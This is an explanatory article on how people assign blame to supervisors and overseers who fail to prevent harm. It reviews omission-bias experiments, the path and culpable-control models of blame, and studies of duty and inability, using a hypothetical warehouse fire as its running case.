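# Blame for supervisors and overseers who fail to prevent harm done by others

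## What does it mean to blame an overseer?

An overseer is a person whose role includes watching or directing others, human or machine, and stepping in when they go wrong. Examples include prison guards, site foremen, parents and staff who monitor automated systems. When someone in their charge does harm, people often blame the overseer too, and sometimes only the overseer. Psychologists have measured how much blame people assign to overseers and what raises or lowers it. Legislators and courts have their own rules about when failing to stop another person is an offence. More recently, researchers have begun to study blame for people who supervise AI systems. In practice, it is unclear whether naming a human overseer creates real accountability or only supplies a person to blame.

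In a hypothetical case, a night-shift worker at a warehouse puts two chemicals on the same shelf. They react and start a fire, and a driver waiting at the loading bay is burned. The supervisor on duty never touches the chemicals and does not want anyone hurt. The worker is the operator, meaning the person closest to the task when the harm occurs, and the supervisor is the overseer.

### Five things people call responsibility

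Was the supervisor responsible for the fire? Sometimes "responsible" means no more than "caused it", and by that measure the worker is the obvious candidate. Lightning could be responsible for a fire in the same way. The supervisor's part, if she had one, was an omission: she let harm happen by not doing something. (People tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.)

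"Responsibility" can also mean a duty. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "role-responsibility" for the duties that come with a distinct place in an organisation, such as looking after other people's welfare. Özen (2011), in *Who Is the Person Responsible?*, repeats an example from the philosopher Graham Haydon that distinguishes this kind of responsibility from fault. Calling Smith responsible for leaving the garden in a mess criticises him, while calling him responsible for keeping it in good order only describes his job. If safe storage was part of the supervisor's job, she was responsible for it all night, including the hours before anything went wrong.

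In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish blame, which is a judgment about a person, from the judgment that an act was wrong. People can call an act wrong without saying more, but someone who blames an overseer is expected to give grounds, such as that she knew about the harm, could have stopped it, and had a duty to do so. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the same theory, attributes this expectation to the harm that public criticism can do to the critic and the community as well as the person blamed.

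A supervisor can be legally liable for harm without being to blame for it. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, gives the example of a food-plant manager who carefully followed the safety precautions but is still liable for tainted meat, under what lawyers call strict liability. People are also blamed for plenty of selfish and thoughtless conduct that breaks no law.

Lastly, a person may have to answer for what happened: to explain her conduct to an employer, an inspector or a court that can attach consequences to the explanation. The supervisor may have to answer for the fire and, having answered well, deserve no blame for it. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists two more uses of the word, for the basic capacity to be a moral agent and for a virtue, as in "a responsible child". Neither is at issue here.)

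Researchers have not always distinguished blame from responsibility. Malle and colleagues dropped "responsibility" from their theory as "hopelessly equivocal", and they had good examples of the confusion. One team told its participants that moral responsibility meant being worthy of blame, while another defined blame as being someone who should bear moral responsibility. Ratings of responsibility also change less than ratings of blame when experimenters vary what a person intended or could foresee. So results from participants who rated "responsibility" may not apply to blame.

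### From cause to blame

Most psychological models of blame describe a series of questions that lead from a harmful event to a judgment of a person. The psychologist Fritz Heider set this pattern in 1958 with five levels. Alicke summarizes them, in order, as mere association with the event, causing it, being able to foresee it, intending it, and a last level at which the observer weighs mitigating circumstances.

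Blaming someone by association, the bottom rung of Heider's ladder, is less plainly a mistake when that person is an overseer. The textbook A First Look treats guilt by association as irrational, and illustrates it with a man who happened to be near an assault. But the sociologist V. Lee Hamilton argued in 1978, in a passage that Özen restates, that societies often judge superiors at this level. People debating the Watergate burglary treated President Nixon as liable for his subordinates whether he had caused the burglary or only allowed it. Hamilton granted that this standard is in a sense more "primitive" on Heider's ladder, but denied that using it makes a society less moral. She thought that some positions carry an obligation to oversee what other people do, and that different positions call for different standards.

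Two later models begin with causation. In Kelly Shaver's 1985 model, the observer first decides whether a person caused the harm, then whether she acted knowingly and voluntarily, and assigns blame only after ruling out acceptable excuses and justifications. This sequence suits an arsonist better than a supervisor who failed to check a shelf. Shaver presented it as a standard and expected judgments that departed from it to contain more errors, but he did not claim that everyone follows it. Bernard Weiner's 1995 model puts more emphasis on control. The observer asks whether a person or something impersonal caused the outcome, then how far the person could control it, then whether anything mitigates the person's responsibility. Related research suggests that people do not blame someone for obesity caused by an uncontrollable medical condition, but may do so if a change of diet would have counteracted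 it. The condition is the cause in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the person had another option, which is also the usual question about an overseer.

### Duty first, then ability

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) made that question a separate step in what they call the path model. An observer notices an event that breaks a norm, here a man's burns, and looks for a person who caused it. If there is none, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If there is one, the observer asks whether that person acted on purpose. Blame for an intentional harm depends on the person's reasons. For an unintended harm, the observer asks whether the person should have prevented it and whether they could have. Malle and colleagues number these last two questions as consecutive steps, with obligation before capacity.

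On the path model, the supervisor belongs on the unintended path, where she earns blame only if the observer finds or assumes that she had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. Her obligation comes from her role. To have the capacity, she must have been able to foresee the danger and physically able to remove it, which takes time, access and the authority to give an order. Obligation is missing if she works at the warehouse next door, even if she could easily have acted, and capacity is missing if she was locked out of the chemical store.

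Malle and colleagues argue that considering duty first saves effort. People can usually tell at once from a job title whether an overseer had a duty, while working out what she knew and could have done takes far more information, and that work is wasted if she had no duty. They allow exceptions, since simply knowing of a risk may give a person a duty to guard against it.

The three psychologists tested the sequence by giving participants bare reports of bad events and letting them ask whatever they wanted. People asked about causes first, then about intention, and after an unintended harm they often asked whether anyone could have prevented it. In a second version, participants accepted or refused offers of information, and the same order appeared even when they had only two seconds to decide. These results support the overall sequence. They are weaker evidence about overseers in particular,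 because the published summary groups duty and capacity under "preventability". The claim that people consider duty first therefore still rests mainly on the argument from economy. The psychologists acknowledge that direct evidence on obligation is also thin, because most experiments use stories in which the person plainly had a duty and never vary it. The first tests of the model as a whole came from their own laboratory.

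A small study, *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2009), fits the model less well. Eighty students read about a drunk teenager whose truck rammed a careful driver at a crossing. They rated each driver from 0 to 8 on how far he caused the accident, how controllable his behaviour was, how well it predicted future accidents, and how much he was to blame. When Mandel analysed the ratings together, only the causal ratings predicted blame. But participants saw the two men's behaviour as about equally controllable, so the story was a weak test of whether control matters, and neither driver was overseeing the other.

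In Mandel's data, blaming one driver more did not go with blaming the other less. Seeing the drunk driver as a strong cause did lower blame for the innocent driver, but no similar effect lowered blame for the drunk one. If the same pattern holds in the warehouse case, the worker's carelessness would reduce blame for a supervisor who did her job but do little to reduce it for one who neglected it.

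### Does the wish to blame come first?

In all the models so far, an observer gathers facts about duty and control and then assigns blame. Mark Alicke, a social psychologist, thinks that the order is often reversed. In his culpable control model, people react at once to a harmful event and the people involved. A negative reaction starts what he calls blame validation, in which observers exaggerate the person's control, accept weaker evidence than usual, or look for facts that support their verdict. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, put the idea more strongly, saying that observers bend evidence to fit an initial hypothesis of blame. The field has moved some way towards this view. Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, trace a shift from treating ordinary people as amateur scientists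 to treating them as moralists, whose judgments of cause and blame influence each other.

In one experiment Alicke reports, participants read about a homeowner who shot a man he took for an intruder. Some learned that the man was a violent burglar, and others that he was the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter, collecting clothes for a beach trip. The second group gave more causal weight to the two beers the homeowner had drunk and to his bad mood, though both details were the same in each version. Those causal ratings did not explain the difference in blame, and Alicke concludes that participants had judged the homeowner first and justified that judgment afterwards.

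Malle and colleagues are not persuaded that a desire to blame explains these results. In studies of this kind that included a comparison group with no information about the victim, the burglar version lowered blame below that group's level, while the boyfriend version typically did not raise it significantly. A desire to blame should have had the opposite effect. They also cite four studies in which participants rated blame and then learned a new fact. Participants lowered their ratings for mitigating facts as readily as they raised them for aggravating ones.

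So people can take an excuse into account when an experimenter states it plainly. Alicke's effects appear when the story leaves something unclear. After a real fire, it is often unclear whether the overseer could have prevented it, because people don't know how long a round of the building takes or what she would have seen from the door. Someone angry about the burns can then decide that she could have prevented them. An overseer without the means to intervene should largely escape blame if observers mostly follow the path model, but she may be blamed anyway if Alicke is right about the unclear cases.

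### How vignette experiments work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short invented case and rate the people in it. Researchers write several versions that differ in one feature, usually assign participants to versions at random, and compare the average ratings.

Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) describe a typical experiment in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*. They recruited 209 people through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $0.20 for a task that took about two and a half minutes. Each participant read a story in which a technician and a manager discuss a cheaper spare part that will change the company's emissions. The versions varied in which of the two made the decision and whether emissions rose or fell. Participants who read about harm rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed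 that each of the two had caused it and, on a separate scale, how much blame each deserved. Separate scales are useful because ratings of cause and blame can differ, as they did in this experiment.

The warehouse fire would make a serviceable vignette. Four details can change while the fire and the burns stay the same:

- the supervisor's duty, which may include checking how workers store chemicals or may stop at the shift roster;
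- her ability to act, depending on whether she has the key and a free hour or is covering three buildings alone;
- her knowledge, which could mean that she saw the shelf, suspected something and looked away, or had no way of telling;
- her rank, as the worker's immediate boss, the manager of the whole site, or an older colleague with no power to give orders.

The difference in blame ratings between two versions of a scenario is easier to interpret than a single rating. Mandel's participants gave the innocent driver, who had the right of way, an average blame rating of 3.38 out of 8, which seems high. Mandel warns that people who are unsure tend to choose ratings near the middle of a scale, but he doubts that this explains the whole figure, because the same participants rated the driver's causal role lower.

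Vignette studies have limits that matter more for overseers than for most subjects. Participants have nothing at stake. They lose no colleague if they blame too freely, nobody challenges their rating, and many may feel no anger at all. They can also be told facts that an investigator would have to dig for, such as that the supervisor had no way of knowing about the shelf. After a real fire, people reconstruct what she knew when they already know the outcome, which invites hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was. Even a vignette that looks complete leaves gaps, and Malle and colleagues point out that participants fill them from whatever clues they find, so they may judge a different case from the one described. Most research on these judgments, according to Alicke and colleagues, has used people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies,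 and many of the recent samples are online workers paid by the task. Vignettes are good evidence about which details people treat as relevant, but much weaker evidence about what an employer or a jury would do to a particular supervisor.

### Real and nominal accountability

A person is truly accountable for a harm when she must answer for it, had both the duty and the means to prevent it, and faces consequences for how she carried out that duty. The consequences need not be bad. If a supervisor made her rounds properly but still missed a mislabelled drum, the inquiry should clear her, and she will still have been held accountable.

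Accountability is nominal when an organisation names someone as answerable but the means to do the job or the consequences for failing at it are missing. Blame is unearned if the means are missing, as when the supervisor covering three buildings without a key loses her job over a shelf she could not have reached. Rules that assign blame by rank alone risk this result. *adambrown.info's Thompson moral responsibility of public officials*, a set of reading notes on the political theorist Dennis Thompson, describes such a rule for governments, which holds whoever is highest in the chain of authority responsible. The notes also record the objection that superiors control their subordinates only imperfectly.

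Imposing no consequences on the supervisor would be the opposite mistake. The safety plan names her as the person in charge of storage, and she had the key, the inventory and an hour to check, but she did not look. Without consequences, the company files a report, the insurer pays the driver, and she works the next shift under the same plan.

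## Is failing to prevent harm blamed less than causing it, and does a duty to protect change that?

Experiments since 1991 have repeatedly found omission bias, the tendency to blame people less for failing to prevent harm than for causing it. If everyone benefited equally from this bias, overseers such as the warehouse supervisor would get off lightly, because most of what they do wrong is failing to act. But the size of the bias varies a great deal from case to case, and there is some evidence that a duty to protect reduces it.

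### A dinner before a tennis final

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) reports the classic experiments. In one, 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania read a story about John, the best tennis player at his club, who faces the star Ivan Lendl in the final of the club's tournament. The winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. Before the two have dinner together on the eve of the match, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. Lendl doesn't suspect that it does. A stomach ache would keep Lendl awake for much of the night and give John a chance of winning.

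The story has several endings. In one, John recommends the house dressing and Lendl orders it. In another, Lendl asks for Italian dressing and John persuades him to change his mind. In a third, Lendl orders the house dressing unprompted and John keeps quiet, although he knows a warning would make Lendl switch. In all of these, Lendl gets his stomach ache and John wins. The students read the endings side by side, rated John's morality in each from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100, and wrote out their reasons.

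Thirty-seven of the 57 students (65%) rated John's silence as less bad than either recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. Results were similar for a second story, in which a witness named Ellen wants to protect a neighbour who caused a car accident. She either lies to the police or tells them nothing, and they fine the wrong driver. Thirty-nine students (68%) judged her silence less harshly than her lie, and nobody judged it more harshly. Among students who drew the distinction, the gap averaged about 28 points out of 100 and ranged from 1 to 70. When the students imagined themselves on a jury in a lawsuit by Lendl, 34 would have made John pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet.

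About a third of the students in each story did not show the bias. Some of them appealed to duty, such as Ellen's duty to report the truth. Students who excused the silence also talked about duty, and one wrote that it was Lendl's responsibility to ask what was in the dressing. Neither John nor Ellen held a position that required them to protect anyone, so we can't tell from these stories how people would blame an overseer who stays silent.

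The tennis story also differs from the warehouse case in intention. John keeps quiet because he wants Lendl to fall ill, whereas the supervisor wants nobody hurt. Spranca and colleagues chose deliberate omissions so that John's intention would be the same in every ending. In ordinary life an omission often comes from ignorance or inattention, and they accept that these are good reasons to judge it more gently. An overseer who forgets a check may therefore be judged more gently both because she meant no harm and because she only failed to act. The tennis story was designed to measure the effect of the second reason.

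### How large is the discount?

Critics of the early research suspected that the bias depended on people seeing both versions of a story at once. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) reran the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited through MTurk. Each participant read only one ending of each story and had to answer five comprehension questions correctly before rating anyone. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their plan publicly before collecting data.

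The bias persisted, and people who read about a harmful action rated it as more immoral than others rated the matching omission, by d = 0.45 in the tennis story and d = 0.47 in the witness story. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.45 means that a random person who read about the action would give a harsher rating than a random person who read about the omission about 62% of the time. For "responsibility" the gaps were 0.53 and 0.40, but participants answered that question by naming a sum of money the victim should receive, so those figures are closer to a damages award than to blame. The tennis results are cleaner because participants always read that story first, before the witness story could influence their answers.

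Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman pooled the published and unpublished evidence they could find in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a preregistered meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average gap was g = 0.45 (g is a close relative of d), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, which runs from a barely noticeable effect to a large one. The gap was wider for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions about what to do. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones, gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most of the corrections.

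Another reason to treat the average of 0.45 cautiously is that an earlier poster about the same project, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, reported g = 0.80 from the same number of samples and articles. The drop suggests that the result depends a good deal on how analysts select and combine the effects. The poster also estimated that about 94% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance.

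The bias varies so much that the kind of case matters more than the average. In *Do no harm* (1996), Jonathan Baron, one of the three original experimenters, gives the extremes he had found. More than 90% of participants showed the bias in a story where someone could save three prisoners only by shooting a fourth. Nobody showed it in some unpublished data about a person who helped to plan a crime and then failed to prevent it. The second case is more interesting for overseers, because participants blamed the omission no less than an act when the person was already implicated in what the other one did. An overseer is also connected to the wrongdoer before the harm occurs, though through a job rather than through helping to plan the harm.

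### Why people are easier on omissions

Of the 26 tennis students who showed the bias and gave usable answers about causation, 22 said that John played a greater causal role when he recommended the dressing than when he kept quiet, and that this justified their ratings. One wrote that the silent John "doesn't plant the seed". But people are not always good judges of their own reasons, and causal judgments can follow from moral ones, as Alicke argued about the homeowner who shot a supposed intruder.

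Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, paired moral stories with versions in which nothing moral was at stake. In one moral pair, a driver taking five sick people to hospital has a cord hanging from his car. Either the cord knocks a climber off the road and down a cliff, or a climber is already falling and the driver does not slow down to let him grab the cord. In the neutral pair, the climber is replaced by a rock and the driver is late for the theatre. The difference between acting and not acting still affected how people interpreted the neutral event, even though hardly anyone would want to condemn a man for letting a rock roll off a road. Cushman and Young conclude that this difference influences moral judgment mainly through its effect on how people judge causation. At least part of the reduction in blame for overseers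 therefore probably comes from an ordinary way of thinking about causes, and would remain even if observers had no wish to excuse or condemn anybody.

Intention is a weaker explanation. In a second experiment by Spranca and colleagues, John was about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it himself. Thirty-three of 36 participants agreed that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not, but 10 of them still thought speaking was more immoral. Across the tennis and witness stories, 35 people saw no difference in intention in at least one story. Twelve of them showed the bias, and none showed the reverse. That is a much smaller share than in the first experiment, but the procedure had changed in several ways, so the drop can't be attributed to intention alone.

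Intention matters more when people see only one version, as they would after a real accident. Jamison and colleagues found that participants rated silence as less intentional than speaking, by d = 0.28 for John and 0.58 for Ellen, even though the story spelled out the same thoughts in both versions. They also report that omissions seemed less causal, by 0.21 to 0.27. But their causation question asked whether John "understood" that his behaviour would affect Lendl, which is about knowledge, so we can't infer much from the answers about whether people saw silence as a weaker cause.

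A third idea is that people may have learned to punish harmful acts rather than failures to act because rules against acts are easier to enforce. If one person drops litter on a beach and nobody picks it up, punishing the litterer is easier than punishing everyone who left it there.

Researchers tested this in four experiments published in 2021, with real money and 580 participants in 123 groups. In the main experiment, 210 volunteers from the Monash Laboratory for Experimental Economics played in groups of five. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units of the game's currency, which cost a victim 120. Two others could then press green buttons to give the victim the money back. This cost 40 units, which they shared if both pressed. The fifth player, who had nothing to gain or lose from the buttons, could propose fines for whoever had pressed red and whoever had not pressed green.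 The fines took effect if the victim agreed, and the victim and the fifth player had to pay one unit for every three they took away. Another version reversed the numbers, so that the harm required two people to act and one to fail to undo it.

Economy explains at most a small part of why participants punished actions more than omissions. If it were the main reason, they should have targeted the lone omitter in the second version, but 32 of 37 groups in that version proposed heavier fines on average for actions than for omissions. In the version with one actor and two omitters, 27 of 35 groups did. Participants spent slightly less on punishing someone who shared responsibility with another player, but this effect was only about half the size of the gap between actions and omissions.

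Of the 110 people who had a chance to fine both kinds of player and ever proposed a fine, 86 fined an omitter at least once. Afterwards, 51% of participants said it was fairer to punish someone for pressing red than for refusing to press green, 30% thought the two equally fair, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the refusal. People who saw a bigger difference in fairness also proposed more lopsided fines, though they may have adjusted their views to match what they had already done. This fits an explanation based on norms, in which people punish acts more because more rules forbid acts than demand rescue. The green-button players could undo the harm, but nobody had told them that they ought to, and participants disagreed about whether they had to. In the terms of the path model, they had capacity without an agreed obligation.

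Omissions are also harder to prove. If an air traffic controller deliberately gives a false all-clear, there is a recording of it, but if she says nothing, there may be no evidence of whether she chose to stay silent or had passed out. Experiments that remove this difference in evidence find a much smaller gap in blame between acts and omissions. Overseers' omissions are probably easier to prove than bystanders', because their jobs produce rosters, checklists and logs that can show what they failed to do.

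### When a missed duty counts as a cause

If people excuse omissions mainly because they seem less causal, then anything that makes an omission seem more like a cause should increase the blame. A duty appears to do this. In a standard philosophical puzzle, some plants die because nobody waters them. Everyone in the world failed to water them, so if failing to water them is a cause of their death, each of us killed the plants. But if Bob had promised to water them, people tend to name only Bob's failure as the cause.

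On the counterfactual account, a person's omission caused a harm if the harm would not have happened had she done what she left undone. Spranca and colleagues take this view for moral purposes. They consider whether another option open to the person would have changed the outcome, regardless of whether she physically did anything. But this test counts too many people's omissions as causes. Suppose that on the night of the warehouse fire a passer-by smells something sharp through the loading door, thinks about mentioning it to someone, and walks on. If the fire would not have started had he spoken up, his omission meets the test just as the supervisor's does.

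According to the norm-based account, when several omissions made a difference to an outcome, people pick the one that broke a rule, a promise or an expectation as the cause. The account also applies to actions. When two people take pens from a cup and leave it empty, observers see the one who was not allowed to take a pen as more of a cause.

The two accounts can be compared by asking how much a person's inaction raised the chance of harm:

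increase in risk = P(fire, given what the person did) − P(fire, on the comparison night)

The answer depends on the night chosen for comparison. Suppose the chance of a fire is 10% if nobody moves the chemicals and 1% if somebody does.

| On the comparison night, the person... | Supervisor | Passer-by |
|---|---|---|
| was not there at all | 0 points | 0 points |
| took the best option open to them | 9 points | 9 points |
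| did what they were supposed to do | 9 points | 0 points |

Many people judge a failure to act by comparing it with what would have happened if the person had been absent. Spranca and colleagues asked 27 participants to imagine being a soldier who wants to avoid a difficult mission and lets a radio message go missing. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and the soldier leaves it. In another, the soldier's body blocks the antenna and the soldier doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 of the 27 judged the second one worse, and nobody judged it better. The 14 seemed to care that in the first ending the message would have been lost even if the soldier had been absent.

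The fire would have started even if the supervisor had stayed at home, but that is a bad excuse for her, because the company employs a supervisor to check the shelves. If she had been away, a different supervisor would normally have been on duty. Comparing her conduct with having no supervisor at all ignores the purpose of the job. If people compare it with what she was supposed to do, she caused the fire in a sense in which the passer-by did not.

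This complicates the path model, in which observers judge causation before duty. With omissions, they may not be able to identify a cause until they know who had a duty. An organisation can therefore make someone a cause by changing the document that assigns duties. If a new safety plan makes the supervisor responsible for storage in three buildings, her failure to check the third becomes a cause of any harm there, even if she had no time to check it or no key.

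### What a duty to protect changes

Most of these duties come with a position. Baron, for example, expects his own doctor to look at his blood test results before filing them, but he would not expect this of another doctor who happened to see them on a table, even one with the same training. His own doctor has in effect made him a promise, which Baron considers part of being someone's doctor.

People also seem to shift responsibility onto whoever holds such a position. Spranca and colleagues asked participants to compare a witness who lies about an accident with one who says nothing while the police prepare to charge the wrong driver. Nine of the 20 whose answers they analysed thought it relevant, in the silent witness's favour, that "the police are responsible, not you". When the only difference was that a friend had also seen the accident, one person thought this relevant in the expected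 direction and two in the opposite one. The researchers had excluded another 12 participants, who saw no moral differences between the endings or gave unrelated reasons. With only 20 students, the result is suggestive at most. If this pattern holds, the supervisor's responsibility reduces the blame on the passer-by at the warehouse, while the passer-by's presence does little to reduce the blame on the supervisor.

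Baron, a utilitarian, thinks the difference between acts and omissions has no moral weight of its own. But he accepts a reason for not intervening when the decision belongs to somebody else. An employee who reports another division's problem to her own boss may help to solve it, but she weakens the arrangement by which each division deals with its own problems. Sometimes the problem is bad enough to justify that. This argument can excuse people outside the line of authority, but it doesn't excuse the person whose decision it is. It makes that person's failure more serious, because everyone else has held back on the assumption that the person in charge will act.

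*Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments comparing judgments of harmful acts, such as telling a lie, with judgments of equivalent omissions, such as deliberately withholding the truth. The experiments varied whether the wrongdoer and victim were friends or strangers, or whether they were equals or one was the other's superior. Participants judged the acts worse overall, but the gap was smaller when the wrongdoer's role carried more responsibility. Haidt and Baron suggest that for people in high-responsibility roles, participants paid more attention to what happened and less to which prohibitions had been broken.

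In one of their stories, which Baron retells, someone sells a car without mentioning a potential problem with it. Participants thought this was worse when the buyer was a friend than when he was a stranger. When the seller lied about the problem, they thought it was almost equally bad whoever the buyer was. A duty therefore seems to remove the leniency that people otherwise show toward omissions.

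This is the best direct evidence that responsibility narrows the gap, but the cases differ from the warehouse one. The seller has a duty to the buyer, who is also the victim. The supervisor has authority over the worker, but the person burned is a driver she may never have met. Haidt and Baron varied duties towards a victim and did not test a duty to control somebody else. Their wrongdoers also acted on purpose, like John at the club.

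The meta-analysis offers only tentative support. Yeung and colleagues compared studies by how much responsibility the person had for the victim. In one statistical model on their poster, the omission effect was stronger where there was no clear responsibility, as Haidt and Baron would predict, but another model showed no significant difference. A machine-learning technique suited to small and varied sets of studies ranked responsibility as the second most important of the features they examined, after whether participants had seen both versions. In the published paper, they report an indication that role responsibility matters, which they found after compensating for low statistical power, but they describe the results on such features as inconclusive across models. On the poster, they call for large new studies that repeat and extend Haidt and Baron's experiments.

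Another experiment by Spranca and colleagues provides some evidence against a strong effect of roles. In it, 48 participants imagined deciding whether to treat an infection, taking the positions of a physician, a patient, and a public health official deciding for many people. Doing nothing and treatment each carried a risk of brain damage, one 15% and the other 20%. As physicians, participants gave the riskier option an average rating of −38 when it was doing nothing and −52 when it was treatment. As officials, they gave −38 and −68. If a duty to protect removed the bias towards inaction, participants should have been less lenient towards inaction as physicians and officials than as patients. But the bias did not differ reliably between the three positions, and was, if anything, largest for the official.

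The medical experiment can be reconciled with Haidt and Baron's. Its participants rated options as if they were making the decision themselves, and intervening could itself injure someone, whereas a car seller who tells the truth injures nobody. Overseers face both kinds of situation. Checking a shelf is nearly harmless, so a supervisor who skips it can't claim to have been avoiding another risk, but shutting down a machine with people nearby could hurt someone, as the medical treatment could. One participant in the medical experiment observed that treating carried a slightly lower risk, "but the blame would be yours" if the damage occurred. Participants preferred inaction in 13% of the comparisons where it was the riskier choice, but preferred treatment in only 2% of those where treatment was riskier.

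Family ties create duties even without a formal role. Baron describes a study in which he and Joan Miller asked college students in the United States and India about a person who needs a bone-marrow transplant and one of the few people who could donate. The American students thought the obligation to donate was much stronger when the patient was the donor's cousin, and many were outraged at the idea of refusing a relative. The Indian students were more likely to see a duty to donate even to a stranger on the other side of the world, and family made less difference to them. Whether an omission breaks a duty therefore depends partly on who is judging it. The donor is not supervising anyone, so the study shows how relationships create a duty to help but not whether they create a duty to restrain others.

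### Is a protector's failure ever judged worse than an act?

None of these studies reports a true reversal, in which people would condemn a guard more for letting a prisoner be beaten than for beating him. Haidt and Baron found a smaller gap between acts and omissions in high-responsibility roles, but people still judged acts worse overall. In the unpublished case of the person who planned a crime and then failed to stop it, the bias disappeared but did not reverse. Yeung and colleagues mention research that found the opposite effect, but it concerns the choice to vaccinate, where many people prefer acting to doing nothing. They list reversals in moral judgment as a subject that needs more study.

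A duty to protect can increase blame for failing to prevent harm without making people blame that failure more than causing the harm. People may well blame a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer far more than a sunbather who does the same, because the lifeguard had a duty. But that comparison is between two omissions, so it doesn't show that people would blame her more for ignoring the swimmer than for holding him under. Likewise, in the car story, keeping quiet to a friend was worse than keeping quiet to a stranger, but there is no sign that it was worse than lying to the friend.

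After a real accident, observers usually make another comparison, between an overseer who failed to act and a different person who did the harm. A supervisor could be blamed more than the worker, even if her omission were less bad than causing the harm herself, because she may have known more or had more power to prevent it. Experiments in which people judge a superior and a subordinate together are relevant to this comparison, but they add rank as a separate factor.

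Of the studies of omissions, the punishment game comes closest to a direct test, because its players judged people who caused harm and people who failed to prevent it in the same event. In a follow-up with 138 participants, the victim lost money only if two players pressed red and two others refused to press green. The average proposed fine was about 4.2 units for those who pressed red and 1.2 for those who refused to help, and all 23 groups were harsher on those who pressed red. But the computer had assigned the green buttons at random, and nobody was paid or asked to protect the victim. A direct test of whether a duty to protect changes blame would assign one of the two players with green buttons to guard the victim's money before the round began, leave the other as a bystander, and compare their fines.

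## Do people excuse an overseer who could not have prevented the harm?

People mostly excuse an overseer when a story makes clear that she could not have prevented the harm. They are much less forgiving when she had the controls in front of her but too little time to use them.

Philosophers have two principles about inability. "Ought implies can" concerns duties, and holds that a person is obligated to do something only if she is able to do it. "Blame implies can" holds that a person deserves blame for failing to do something only if she could have done it. Suppose the warehouse supervisor has no key to the chemical store. If ought implies can, she had no duty to move the chemicals that night. If only blame implies can, she had the duty all along but deserves no blame for failing in it. (The law has a counterpart in the defence of impossibility.)

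Whether a person "can" act depends on more than physical strength. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* takes one moderate definition from the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji. It requires that the person have the opportunity to act, that she be physically and psychologically able to do so, and that success not be strictly out of her control. A healthy supervisor with a key who learns of the danger one second before the fire lacks only the opportunity.

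### A lifeguard and two swimmers

*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight online experiments on ordinary Americans' views. In one, 41 participants read about Jessica, a lifeguard at a remote beach. Two swimmers are drowning so far apart that she can't reach both, so she rescues one and the other dies. Given four statements about whether Jessica had a duty to rescue both swimmers and whether she could, 93% of participants chose the one saying she had the duty but was unable to fulfil it. Yet participants strongly disagreed that she deserved blame for the death, with an average rating of 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7.

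Another experiment varied only whether a man was able to save a small girl who fell into a pond when nobody else was around. He either could swim well enough to save her or suddenly lost the use of his legs. Among participants who answered questions about his moral obligation, average blame was 4.05 when he could have saved her and 2.03 when he couldn't. In a third story, Walter promises to pick up a friend from the airport but has a serious car accident. Eighty-five percent of one group said he was obligated but unable, while 97% of another group, who chose among statements about blame, said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that ordinary morality rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

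Participants were more sceptical of psychological inability. When depression rather than a car accident kept Walter from the airport, only 32% agreed that he was literally unable to go, and average blame rose from 1.95 to 4.49. Participants also blamed a playground safety worker more for failing to pick up broken glass if he had a panic attack than if his legs were paralysed. People may therefore blame an overseer who freezes in an emergency more than one who is unconscious.

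Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, argue that the answer options produced the result about duties. "Obligated, but not able" is a good summary of a story in which Walter makes a promise and then has an accident, so participants could choose it even if they thought the accident had cancelled his duty. Kurthy and colleagues gave 123 people the airport story with different wordings:

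| How the main options connected duty and inability | Obligated | Not obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "obligated, *but* not able" or "not obligated, *and* not able" | 88% | 12% |
| "Obligated, *even if* not able" or "not obligated, *because* not able" | 5% | 88% |
| Original connectives, with the inability mentioned first | 47.5% | 52.5% |

In another study, 23 of 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" said they did not mean that Walter was still under the obligation after his accident.

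Kurthy and colleagues then reran several of the stories with clearer options. Of 42 people who read about Jessica, 79% said she was not obligated to save both swimmers, because she was unable to. Twenty-eight of the 42 chose "no blame", the lowest point on a seven-point scale, and the average was 1.67. Removing the words "because" and "even if", which might have steered people towards an answer, changed the share who saw no obligation in the playground story only from 88% to 84%.

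The change of wording does not explain everything in the earlier results. Buckwalter and Turri also described a man whose legs had been paralysed since birth, and 95% of participants said that he ought to save the drowning girl but couldn't. They can't have meant that he had a duty until he lost the ability to save her, because he had never been able to. Kurthy and colleagues reran only the version with sudden paralysis. Some of their participants who still saw an obligation explained that Jessica should at least try to reach both swimmers, or that it was her job, which sounds like Hart's role-responsibility.

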